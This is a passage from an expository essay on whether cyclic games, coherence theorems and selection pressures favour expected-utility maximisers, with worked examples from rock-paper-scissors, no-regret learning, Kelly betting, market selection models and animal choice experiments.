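Thinking harder about the opponent can still lead a player to any of the three ordinary moves. A player might choose rock because they expect scissors, and expect scissors because they think the opponent expects paper. They might think the opponent expects paper because the opponent believes the player expects rock, and so on round the cycle. Game theorists call a strategy that survives this kind of reasoning rationalizable. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984) argues that rationality alone neither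 rules out such a strategy nor requires equilibrium play.

This defence of coherence is easy to make because the beliefs need not be true. A player who has lost a hundred rounds with rock could be coherent and still expect scissors next time. A single move is almost no evidence of whether a player is coherent, because some belief would nearly always justify it.

### A mixture that no opponent can exploit

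Announcing your strategy before the opponent chooses is no disadvantage if you can announce a mixture, although a player who announces a pure move such as rock will lose to paper. This follows from the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928. In any finite two-player zero-sum game, the most you can guarantee by announcing your mixture first equals the least that an opponent who announces first can limit you to. That amount is the value of the game. At least one mixture therefore earns the value or more on average against every opponent, including one who knows the mixture in advance. The theorem doesn't require the strategies to have a ranking, so it also holds when they cycle.

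A coherent agent has a reason to play rock, paper and scissors equally often if it expects its opponent to learn its habits and respond. Every other mixture then has a negative expected payoff, so an agent with one fixed utility function and this belief will choose the equal mixture, which it can play with a die. If it instead expects the opponent to play all three moves equally often, each of its own moves has an expected payoff of zero, and it has no reason to prefer the equal mixture to always playing rock.

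The Stackelberg value is the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy first, when the other side then best responds. In a zero-sum game it equals the equilibrium value. In other games it is often higher, because a credible commitment can influence what the other side does.

### Where the guarantee runs out

A computer can quickly find the safe mixture for a game whose payoff matrix is small enough to write down. Go's matrix is too large for that, and superhuman Go programs still lose to the attacker that amateurs beat. Such agents must choose among the strategies they can compute, and every one of those may lose to some other strategy.

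The theorem also doesn't extend to three players. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three toss fair coins, everybody averages zero. But if the other two secretly share one coin toss before each round, they always match, so you differ from them half the time and lose 1 a round on average, whatever mixture you play. This loss comes from their coordination rather than from any flaw in your play.

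When players' interests partly coincide, a player can still play safely, but doing so can be a poor choice. Two friends who can't communicate each go to the café or the station, and each earns 1 if they meet. Tossing a coin guarantees an average of 0.5 wherever the other goes, but if both know they usually meet at the café, they can go there and each earn 1.

Even in zero-sum games, safe play forgoes gains, as the equal mixture does against a player who always chooses rock. The mixture does profit when the opponent makes a move that is bad against it, such as the forfeit above, which gives it 0.1 each time. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves a general version for opponents that use a common family of learning methods. A fixed safe mixture earns an amount beyond the game's value that is proportional to the number of moves that are bad against it, because the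 learner needs time to abandon each one. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no such moves, so the safe player earns nothing.

### Paying to switch as rivals change

An agent that doesn't play safe may pay to switch strategies whenever its rivals change theirs. It may eventually return to its original strategy with less money, which looks like a money pump.

Whether an agent's choices over time are coherent depends on what the agent learned along the way. De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, give the example of a chief executive who can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. The project returns 4 if conditions turn out well and nothing otherwise.

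| | Never invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good conditions** | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| **Bad conditions** | 0 | −1 | −2 |

In either case, investing and then pulling back is worse than never investing. But the executive may have had good reason to expect success at first, then received bad news after paying for the first round. Pulling back was the better choice at that point, since it limited the loss to 1.

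An agent's information can't justify every sequence of choices. If many firms face this choice, at most two-thirds of them can rationally invest and then pull back. Each firm that pulls back loses 1 and each that continues gains at most 2, so if more than two-thirds pulled back, firms would lose money on average by investing. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that an argument of this kind can always determine whether a sequence of choices is justifiable. A sequence is unjustifiable if and only if some rule for deviating from it would make the agent better off along that sequence and no worse off anywhere else, whatever the agent knew.

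We can also judge an agent that keeps switching moves by its record. Suppose its rival plays each move equally often over a long match, so never switching earns zero, and suppose the agent pays 0.1 to switch before every round. If it forecasts the rival's next move correctly half the time, and its errors are split evenly between the other two moves, it earns 0.25 a round before fees and 0.15 after them. It may return to rock dozens of times without being money-pumped. At 35% accuracy, it earns 0.025 before fees and loses 0.075 after them. It breaks even at 40%. An agent that keeps paying to switch below that level is wasting money, but the cause could be overconfidence in its forecasts rather than cyclic preferences.

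### Steering a learner

A rival who can predict how an agent learns can also choose moves to shape what the agent believes. Suppose a learner starts by playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. After each round, it raises the weight on each move by about 10% for every point that move would have earned, and lowers it by a similar proportion for every point it would have lost. This is multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret method. A rival who knows the rule can play paper, rock and scissors in turn.

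| Round | Learner's chances of rock, paper and scissors | Rival's move | Rival's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | Paper | 0 |
| **2** | 30.1%, 33.2%, 36.7% | Rock | 0.035 |
| **3** | 30.1%, 36.7%, 33.2% | Scissors | 0.067 |
| **4** | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | Paper | 0 |

Every three rounds, the learner returns to its original state about 0.1 poorer. This is the closest a cycle among strategies comes to a money pump, and the learner's goal stays the same throughout.

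However, the loss depends on how sharply the learner reacts. If it changes the weights by about 5% a point, it loses half as much. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that with continuous adjustment, the rival's total gain would depend only on where the learner's running totals began and ended, so a rival who brought those totals back to where they started would gain nothing. But very small adjustments also make the learner slower to give up bad moves. The best compromise is to make the adjustment inversely proportional to the square root of the match's length. The rival in the table would then win about 33 points over 10,000 rounds and about 333 over a million, or about a tenth as much per round in the longer match.

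Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a rival's extra gain per round shrinks towards zero over a long match if the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same amount. By the minimax theorem, some single move would earn the learner at least the game's value on average against all the rival's moves in the match, whatever their order. A no-regret learner does nearly as well as the best single move, so it earns nearly the value too, and the rival gets only what is left. This holds even if the rival leads the learner round the cycle for the whole match.

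This protection fails when interests are mixed. The next table slightly adapts one of their examples. Each cell gives the rival's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival plays top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Rival plays bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The rival wants to play bottom while the learner plays right. If the rival commits to playing bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is middle, and the rival loses 2. If the rival plays bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 when the learner plays right. The rival's Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

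Now suppose the learner always plays whichever strategy has the highest total so far. The rival plays top for 500 rounds, during which the learner plays left, and then plays bottom for 500 rounds. Left's total falls from 50 to 0 over the next 50 rounds, and the learner switches to right. Middle is now the best reply, but its total still includes the 500 points it would have lost in the first half, so the learner plays right for the last 450 rounds. The rival earns 900 points in total, an average of 0.9 a round.

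By the usual measure the learner has no regret, because it earned 0 in total and no single option played throughout would have earned more. But in the 450 rounds when it chose right, it would have earned 450 points by playing middle. A stricter measure, swap regret, counts what the learner could have gained by replacing one option with another in only the rounds when it chose that option. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that a learner with low swap regret avoids this kind of trap because it tracks its regret separately for each action. Deng and colleagues prove that no rival can earn more than the rival's own Stackelberg value per round against such a learner.

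The steered learner chose sensibly given its belief that the future would resemble the average of the past. Its mistaken belief about the rival was compatible with coherence, so coherence alone doesn't prevent steering. A better learning rule helps, as does enough suspicion to ask why the rival is playing as it does.

Rivals face limits too. A rival that doesn't know the learner's payoffs may have to discover the best commitment by playing, and a general method for this in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) may take exponentially many rounds. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that even planning the most profitable sequence of moves can be computationally hard.

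Low swap regret is not enough to protect several learners from manipulation. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) give the example of independent sellers on an online marketplace whose owner wants to profit from the way their pricing programs learn. Even if each program has low swap regret, the owner may gain by manipulating them together. The sellers could protect themselves by privately sharing random numbers, which lets them act as a single player, but they may not trust each other, and the law may restrict what they can share. Collina and colleagues construct programs that resist manipulation without sharing anything, but these must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Collina and colleagues also prove that no fast method can give the same protection in all games unless finding equilibria is much easier than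 computer scientists believe.

Extra players can also hurt the rival. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the player trying to exploit them earns less than its Stackelberg value, which can't happen against a single learner.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

So far the question has been whether cycles prevent coherence. Writers on AI also disagree about whether exploitation would produce coherence even without cycles.

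The pizza example comes from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that anyone who avoids self-defeating choices must look as if they have consistent values and probabilities. He says many theorems point to this conclusion. In another of his examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. No fixed relative value for apples and oranges fits all her trades.

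He concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but thinks humans won't notice mistakes that are too subtle for a powerful AI to find in itself. The Go programs give a reason to doubt this, because amateurs can exploit a weakness that a superhuman program overlooks, although that weakness is in its play and not in its preferences.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem proves an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another by the agent's own standards and better in no respect. He examines the results usually cited as proof. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that are certain to lose money overall, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

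The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent must be coherent. It shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Pearce's lemma has the same limitation because it assumes a numerical payoff for each player in every outcome. The lemma can show that players in a cycle may be coherent, but not that they must be.

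Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete. Such an agent might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, leaving it with the original egg and one dollar less.

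But nothing in the agent's preferences forces it to make the second swap. Thornley suggests that the agent follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The agent would then keep the album. He argues that this policy blocks every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences and never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can plan ahead.

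Some critics replied that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that theorems with extra assumptions are still relevant evidence. Others argued that an agent following his policy would look from the outside like one that had settled on a value for everything. Thornley answered that predictions about an agent depend on what it cares about. Someone who keeps paying to trade vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if they care about the flavour, but not if they want the sequence of trades. This is the problem, discussed earlier, of describing options together with their context.

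*Let's look for coherence theorems* tries to make the disputed claim precise enough to test, as the claim that every strategy that doesn't maximise expected utility is dominated in games where one player learns about a hidden fact over time. It gives a counterexample in which the player may refuse to play, or may name any whole number and win unless it matches a hidden one. Refusing isn't dominated, because any number the player names could be the one that loses. Yet no probabilities justify refusing, because they must add up to 1 over infinitely many numbers, so some number is so unlikely to be the hidden one that naming it is worth the risk.

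The counterexample requires infinitely many numbers. With ten numbers, a player who thinks them equally likely should refuse if losing is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. *Equivalence between best responses and undominated* extends Pearce's lemma from finite games to those with compact sets of strategies, a condition that the infinite list of whole numbers does not meet. The post reports that the claim holds for games that last one turn, and leaves open whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum length. Its counterexample also involves no rivals, so it counts against a general theorem but does not show that maximising is a bad way to play against an adversary.

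*Contra "Strong Coherence"* doubts that capable agents have one fixed utility function. It proposes that people and animals are better described as having values that influence them only in some contexts, and that agents with changeable values wouldn't choose to become maximisers. Its author calls this low-confidence speculation. One reply suggests a middle position, in which agents tend to remove the conflicts they notice among things they currently care about without ever becoming maximisers overall.

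Cycles among strategies are not evidence against Yudkowsky's position, because an agent can keep switching strategies while maximising one utility function. But they do make success in contests poor evidence for his conclusion. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors by rolling a die can't be exploited at that game, whether or not they can decide between the egg and the album.

Adaptive rivals complicate Thornley's side as well. His policy works for an agent that knows what trades are coming, but these rivals choose their next move after seeing the agent's last one. He accepts that an agent without this knowledge may lose through ignorance, even if nothing is wrong with its preferences. Most losses in cyclic contests are of this kind. Blaming an agent's preferences for such a loss would require showing it all the rival's future offers at the start and seeing whether it still paid to end up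 where it started.

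## Does selection favour expected-utility maximisers?

Selection does not reliably favour agents that maximise expected utility. In some models, coherent agents go broke while agents that follow simple rules survive. In others, the winners are coherent but maximise something other than what selection favours. Many models include only coherent agents, so they can show which beliefs or goals spread but not whether coherence spreads.

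### A bet with good odds

Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet any share of their money on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, winning or losing the amount they bet.

| Share staked on heads | Growth in average wealth per round | Long-run growth of one gambler's wealth per round |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 2% | 1.5% |
| **20%** | 4% | 2.0% |
| **40%** | 8% | −0.2% |
| **100%** | 20% | Ruin at the first loss |

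A risk-neutral agent, whose utility is its wealth, maximises its average wealth by staking everything every round. It has a 0.6% chance of lasting ten rounds and is certain to go broke eventually. Wealth grows fastest in the long run if the agent stakes 20% each round. This stake follows the Kelly rule, which *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) defines as the rule that maximises the expected growth rate of wealth.

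The agent that goes broke is coherent and has correct beliefs. The survivor could be a machine that always stakes 20% and has no beliefs about the coin. An observer could describe the machine as maximising the expected logarithm of its wealth, but only while the coin stays the same. If heads became 55% likely, an agent with that goal would cut its stake to 10%, but the machine would keep staking 20% and its wealth would stop growing. The example has no rivals, so neither result depends on rivals adapting.

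Whether selection favours the risk-neutral gambler depends on whether we count total wealth or survivors. If a million of them each toss their own coin, about 6,000 remain after ten rounds, each with 1,024 times their original money. Together they hold 6.2 times what the group started with, compared with 1.5 times for a million gamblers who stake 20%. By round 27, about one is likely to be left. In a discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias, one participant conceded that creatures maximising expected distant returns would have the highest expected returns, but saw little reason to expect selection to produce them.

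If the million gamblers all bet on the same coin, they all go broke in the same round. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) applies this idea to investors. Rational investors all hold the same well-diversified portfolio, so one unforeseen change can wipe them all out. Irrational investors each put everything into one randomly chosen asset. They do worse individually, but some survive whatever happens because their bets vary, not because they are coherent or adapt to rivals.

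Firms can fail in a similar way. As Blume and Easley report, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) modelled a firm that maximises the expected present value of its dividends. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. The firm pursues one fixed goal throughout, but it would keep a larger reserve if its goal were only to survive.

### Selection among traders

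In the 1950s, the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximised profits. Alchian added that firms need only do better than their actual competitors, even if all of them perform poorly. Later writers extended the argument to investors, claiming that those with wrong beliefs lose their money to those with accurate ones.

In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) work through a simple case in which it rains on 60% of days and two traders buy tickets that pay out on wet or dry days. One trader correctly puts the chance of rain at 60%, and the other puts it at 50%. Both maximise the expected logarithm of what they consume, so they invest the same share of their wealth and divide it between the tickets in proportion to their beliefs. Ticket prices reflect the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, so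 if the traders start equally rich, prices imply a 55% chance of rain.

Each wet day multiplies the accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each dry day by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Staking 20% on the coin gives the same results, so the ratio grows by about 2% a day. On average, the accurate trader has 99% of the wealth after about 230 days, and prices imply a chance of rain close to 60%. A statistician would use the same calculation to update the probabilities of two theories about the weather, which is why Blume and Easley call the market a Bayesian learner. Norman shows that under logarithmic utility and a common type of belief, shares of consumption follow the replicator equation.

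A trader's survival depends on patience as well as accuracy. If an accurate trader reinvests 95% of its wealth each day and a mistaken one reinvests 98%, the accurate trader gains about 2% a day on the other from better bets but loses about 3% by saving less. The mistaken trader ends up with nearly all the wealth, and prices settle at the wrong odds. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index, which is the logarithm of the trader's discount factor (the weight it gives to consumption one period later) minus a measure of how far its beliefs are from the truth. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes.

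A trader's index doesn't depend on who else is trading, so it ranks all the traders on one scale and cycles can't occur. This is why selection settles here but can cycle forever in rock-paper-scissors.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove that discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives whenever the allocation is Pareto optimal, meaning nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Complete markets, in which traders can buy a claim on every possible outcome at every date, guarantee such an allocation. Sandroni (2000) had reached a similar conclusion for a particular kind of economy, where only traders with correct expectations survived among those who were equally patient. Even when nobody started with correct beliefs, traders who were persistently wrong did not survive alongside one who learned.

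Attitudes to risk don't affect survival in these theorems. This is consistent with the fate of the risk-neutral gambler, whom the model excludes. *The Market Organism* assumes that extra consumption becomes ever more valuable as consumption approaches zero, so its traders never risk everything.

Every trader in these theorems maximises expected utility, including those who vanish, so the theorems show selection for accurate beliefs and patience, not for expected-utility maximisation. An earlier model by Blume and Easley (1992) includes traders who follow arbitrary rules. A trader's share of wealth grows fastest in that model if they save as much as anyone and divide their investment according to the true probabilities. A trader with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs would divide it this way. But an expected-utility maximiser with a different utility function can lose to someone whose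 rule no rational trader would use.

### When mistaken traders survive

When markets are incomplete, traders can't buy claims on some outcomes, and selection can favour traders with less accurate beliefs. In Blume and Easley's example, optimists bid up the price of an asset. Accurate traders see that it now offers a poor return, so they consume more and save less. This is the best choice by their own standards, but the optimists save more and accumulate the wealth. Who ends up with the wealth depends on how traders respond to one another through prices.

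Bradford De Long and colleagues (1990) showed that traders with wrong beliefs can earn higher expected returns by taking more risk, but higher expected returns don't guarantee survival, as the coin example shows. In 1991 they argued that overconfident traders could come to dominate a market, but they assumed that trading doesn't affect prices. Blume and Easley object that under this assumption the overconfident traders aren't really trading with the accurate ones, who might otherwise profit from the mispricing that overconfident traders cause.

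Leonid Kogan and colleagues (2006) argued that irrational traders can still affect prices when their share of wealth has become negligible. Among firms, Blume and Easley found that only profit maximisers persist in any steady state of their model. But each firm's profitability depends on how capital is spread among the others, so the economy may never reach a steady state, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

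Simulations also show that these conditions can be narrow. In *Wealth Evolution and Distorted Financial Forecasts* (LeBaron, 2007), wealth moves towards the best forecasting methods when all investors have logarithmic utility, but LeBaron warns that the claim that markets select for rational investors needs many caveats.

Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, models disciplined traders alongside traders who rely on emotion or rules of thumb. Disciplined traders profit from the others' errors, and the others benefit because disciplined traders make trading easier and correct prices. In one numerical example, disciplined traders settle at 37.5% of the market. Removing their extra costs, as automated trading might, raises this to 62.5%, and the others disappear only if discipline becomes much cheaper than guesswork. If each group harms the other instead,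 the market moves towards whichever group starts above a threshold. Each group's success depends on the other's size, but Zhang assumes these effects and does not test the model on data. The model also does not establish whether either group is coherent, since a trader can follow a rule of thumb consistently.

### A dominated strategy that survives because of a cycle

In a cyclic game, agents who choose the best reply can fail to drive out agents who choose badly. Dekel and Scotchmer's *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) adds a fourth move, here called hiding, to rock-paper-scissors. Among the three ordinary moves, a win earns 2.35, a tie 1 and a loss 0. Hiding earns 1.1 against each ordinary move and 0 against itself, and any ordinary move earns 0.1 against hiding. Playing rock, paper and scissors equally often earns an average of 1.117 against each ordinary move and 0.1 against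 hiding. This mixture therefore dominates hiding, which is never a best reply, whatever an agent believes about the opponent.

Suppose some players always hide and the rest, the optimisers, choose the best reply to what the population did in the previous generation. If the optimisers all played rock last time, they all play paper now, then scissors, then rock again. They always tie with one another, so each earns 1 from those meetings, less than the 1.1 a hider earns against an optimiser.

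| Share of players who hide | Hider's payoff | Optimiser's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **25%** | 0.825 | 0.775 |
| **50%** | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **75%** | 0.275 | 0.325 |

The population settles at half hiders and half optimisers, while the optimisers keep cycling through their three moves. The optimisers are coherent, since they maximise their expected payoff given their beliefs, but they expect each generation to play as the last one did, and they are wrong every time. The hiders are incoherent if the payoffs measure what they want. Selection preserves both types only because the optimisers keep adapting to one another.

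The result also depends on the population containing no better rule, since, as Alchian's point about the race suggests, selection can favour a rule only if it is already present. Against this half-and-half population, a player who rolled a die to choose among the ordinary moves would earn about 0.61, and one who always played the move that beats the optimisers' move would earn 1.225. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that dominated strategies die out if players can inherit any mixture and every mixture is present at the start.

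### Preferences that change what rivals do

The models so far show whether an agent with a given goal survives. In another group of models, the goals themselves evolve. Each agent maximises its own utility function, but its success depends on the true payoffs of the game, such as money or offspring.

For example, suppose two sellers each decide how many crates to bring to a market. The price of a crate in pounds is 12 minus the total number of crates, and the crates cost nothing to produce. Two accurate sellers bring 4 crates each and earn £16. An optimist believes that the price will be £3 higher than it will be, and so brings more. If each seller knows the other's type, a seller earns:

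| | Rival is accurate | Rival is an optimist |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate seller** | £16 | £9 |
| **Optimist** | £18 | £10 |

An accurate rival sees that the optimist will bring extra crates and so brings only 3. Against either type, an optimist earns more than an accurate seller would, so optimists take over and the average profit falls from £16 to £10. If the rival can't tell who is an optimist and brings 4 crates as usual, the optimist earns £13.75, less than the £16 an accurate seller would earn.

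Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that some degree of distortion helps the player in almost every game with continuous choices and for almost every family of distortions. A small distortion directly reduces the player's payoff very little, because the player stays near the best choice, but the rival's reaction usually has a larger effect. Overestimating the price by 10p costs the optimist about a quarter of a penny if the rival doesn't react and gains it about 13p if the rival does. Selection therefore doesn't lead the population to maximise true payoffs.

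The main result assumes that players see one another's preferences perfectly, though Heifetz and colleagues give an example where it also holds with imperfect observation. The winners, who maximise a distorted utility, and the losers, who maximise their true payoffs, are both coherent, and the losers do worse because rivals respond to the losers' preferences. The theorem therefore counts against the idea that selection produces agents who want what selection rewards, but it does not compare coherent agents with incoherent ones.

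Recent work extends the idea to particular preferences. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), players with full information evolve to care about their opponents' payoffs, and some reward altruists and punish selfishness. These preferences benefit them by changing how opponents treat them. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a visible commitment has the opposite effect. People who cooperate when they expect others to do so value an AI with a known moral commitment, but its presence makes them easier for selfish people to exploit. Once these cooperators are common enough, selfish people always earn more, so selection reduces demand for the AI.

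Selection can also favour mistaken reasoning. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) simulates players who think only a few steps ahead. Under strong selection, positively biased reasoning was the most common kind, and more than 60% of the population used it in one version. Most of those players reasoned at the second level, so they hadn't evolved towards unlimited foresight.

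### Choosing by regret

An agent that has no idea what its opponent will do might refuse to assign probabilities. It could instead use maxmin, a cautious rule that selects the option with the best worst case. Or it could minimise its worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between what an option earns and what the best option would have earned. Suppose two players each earn 1 if both choose left, 2 if both choose right, and 0 otherwise. Both options have a worst case of 0, so maxmin doesn't favour either. The largest possible regret is 2 for left and 1 for right, so an agent minimising regret chooses right.

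In *Smart Representations*, Galeazzi and Franke compared these rules over 100,000 randomly generated games. Their expected-utility player treats every move by the opponent as equally likely. The table shows average true payoffs against that player.

| Rule | Games with 2 moves | Games with 2 to 10 moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected utility, equal probabilities** | 6.663 | 6.929 |
| **Smallest worst-case regret** | 6.663 | 6.564 |
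| **Maxmin** | 6.486 | 6.484 |

The regret rule beats maxmin, even though the maxmin player sees the true payoffs. It ties with expected utility in games with two moves, where the two rules always make the same choice, and loses to it in larger games. The ranking was the same when agents made decisions alone, so it doesn't depend on rivals adapting.

The regret rule can also choose in cycles. Among the three earlier gambles that pay $100, $200 or $300 in different orders, it picks B over A, C over B, and A over C, because each choice limits the worst regret to $100 instead of $200. With only two possible outcomes, it makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser who thinks them equally likely, so it can't cycle. The rule therefore did as well as expected utility only where its choices were coherent.

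Galeazzi and Franke still find an advantage for caring about regret. An agent that has probabilities and minimises expected regret makes the same choices as one that maximises expected payoff. If players have no probabilities in 2% of encounters, those who care about regret do slightly better overall than those who care about true payoffs, who fall back on maxmin in those encounters. The more successful players therefore choose as expected-payoff maximisers would in 98% of encounters and follow the regret rule in the rest. A player who always assigned reasonable probabilities would do better still.

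*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* examines selection when complex strategies carry a fitness penalty. In a single game, selection favours a simple fixed action, such as always staking 20%. Across many games, maximising one subjective utility function becomes stable if the penalty for each context-specific instruction is large enough. Selection can therefore favour maximisers even when nobody exploits inconsistency. The function can include concern for others, so again it need not match the true payoffs.

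### Animals that seem to choose in cycles

Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer (2007) argued that an animal maximising its fitness can appear to violate transitivity. Changes in hunger could produce this effect. A hungry bird might prefer an open field, which has the most seeds and the most hawks, to a hedge, and the hedge to a safe thicket with few seeds. When full, it might rank them the other way round. A researcher who compared the field with the hedge and the hedge with the thicket while the bird was hungry, then the thicket with the field after it had eaten, would record a cycle. This cycle involves no rival, and the bird's choices are coherent with respect to survival. Testing all three pairs at the same level of hunger would remove the cycle.

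Some preference cycles appear even when an animal's state doesn't change. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, a monkey named Ada made cyclic choices among some foods when she was sated. Chance could produce some of these cycles, because a sated animal may hardly care which food it gets and each pair was offered only a couple of times.

Worms provide a clearer case. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that, when roundworms chose between pairs of smells at one combination of doses, they preferred the first smell to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The researchers checked that this cycle didn't come from combining the choices of worms with different preferences. They trace it to the way smells affect one another's signals inside a single nerve cell, which suggests a sensory limitation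 rather than a clever response to the worm's surroundings.

Transitive choices are nevertheless widespread. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* cites examples in primates, birds, fish, bees and slime moulds. Male fruit flies choosing between females from ten strains ranked all ten consistently. Coin flips for each of the 45 pairs would produce a perfect ranking about once in ten million attempts. According to the paper, such choices don't prove that an animal maximises utility, because they don't test whether it prefers more of a good thing to less. When tested with different amounts of food, *C. elegans* did choose as if it were maximising utility. The same species chose consistently among foods but in a cycle among smells, at doses the researchers had to search for. That is compatible with Omohundro's view that selection corrects only the mistakes that harm an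 animal in the circumstances it actually faces.
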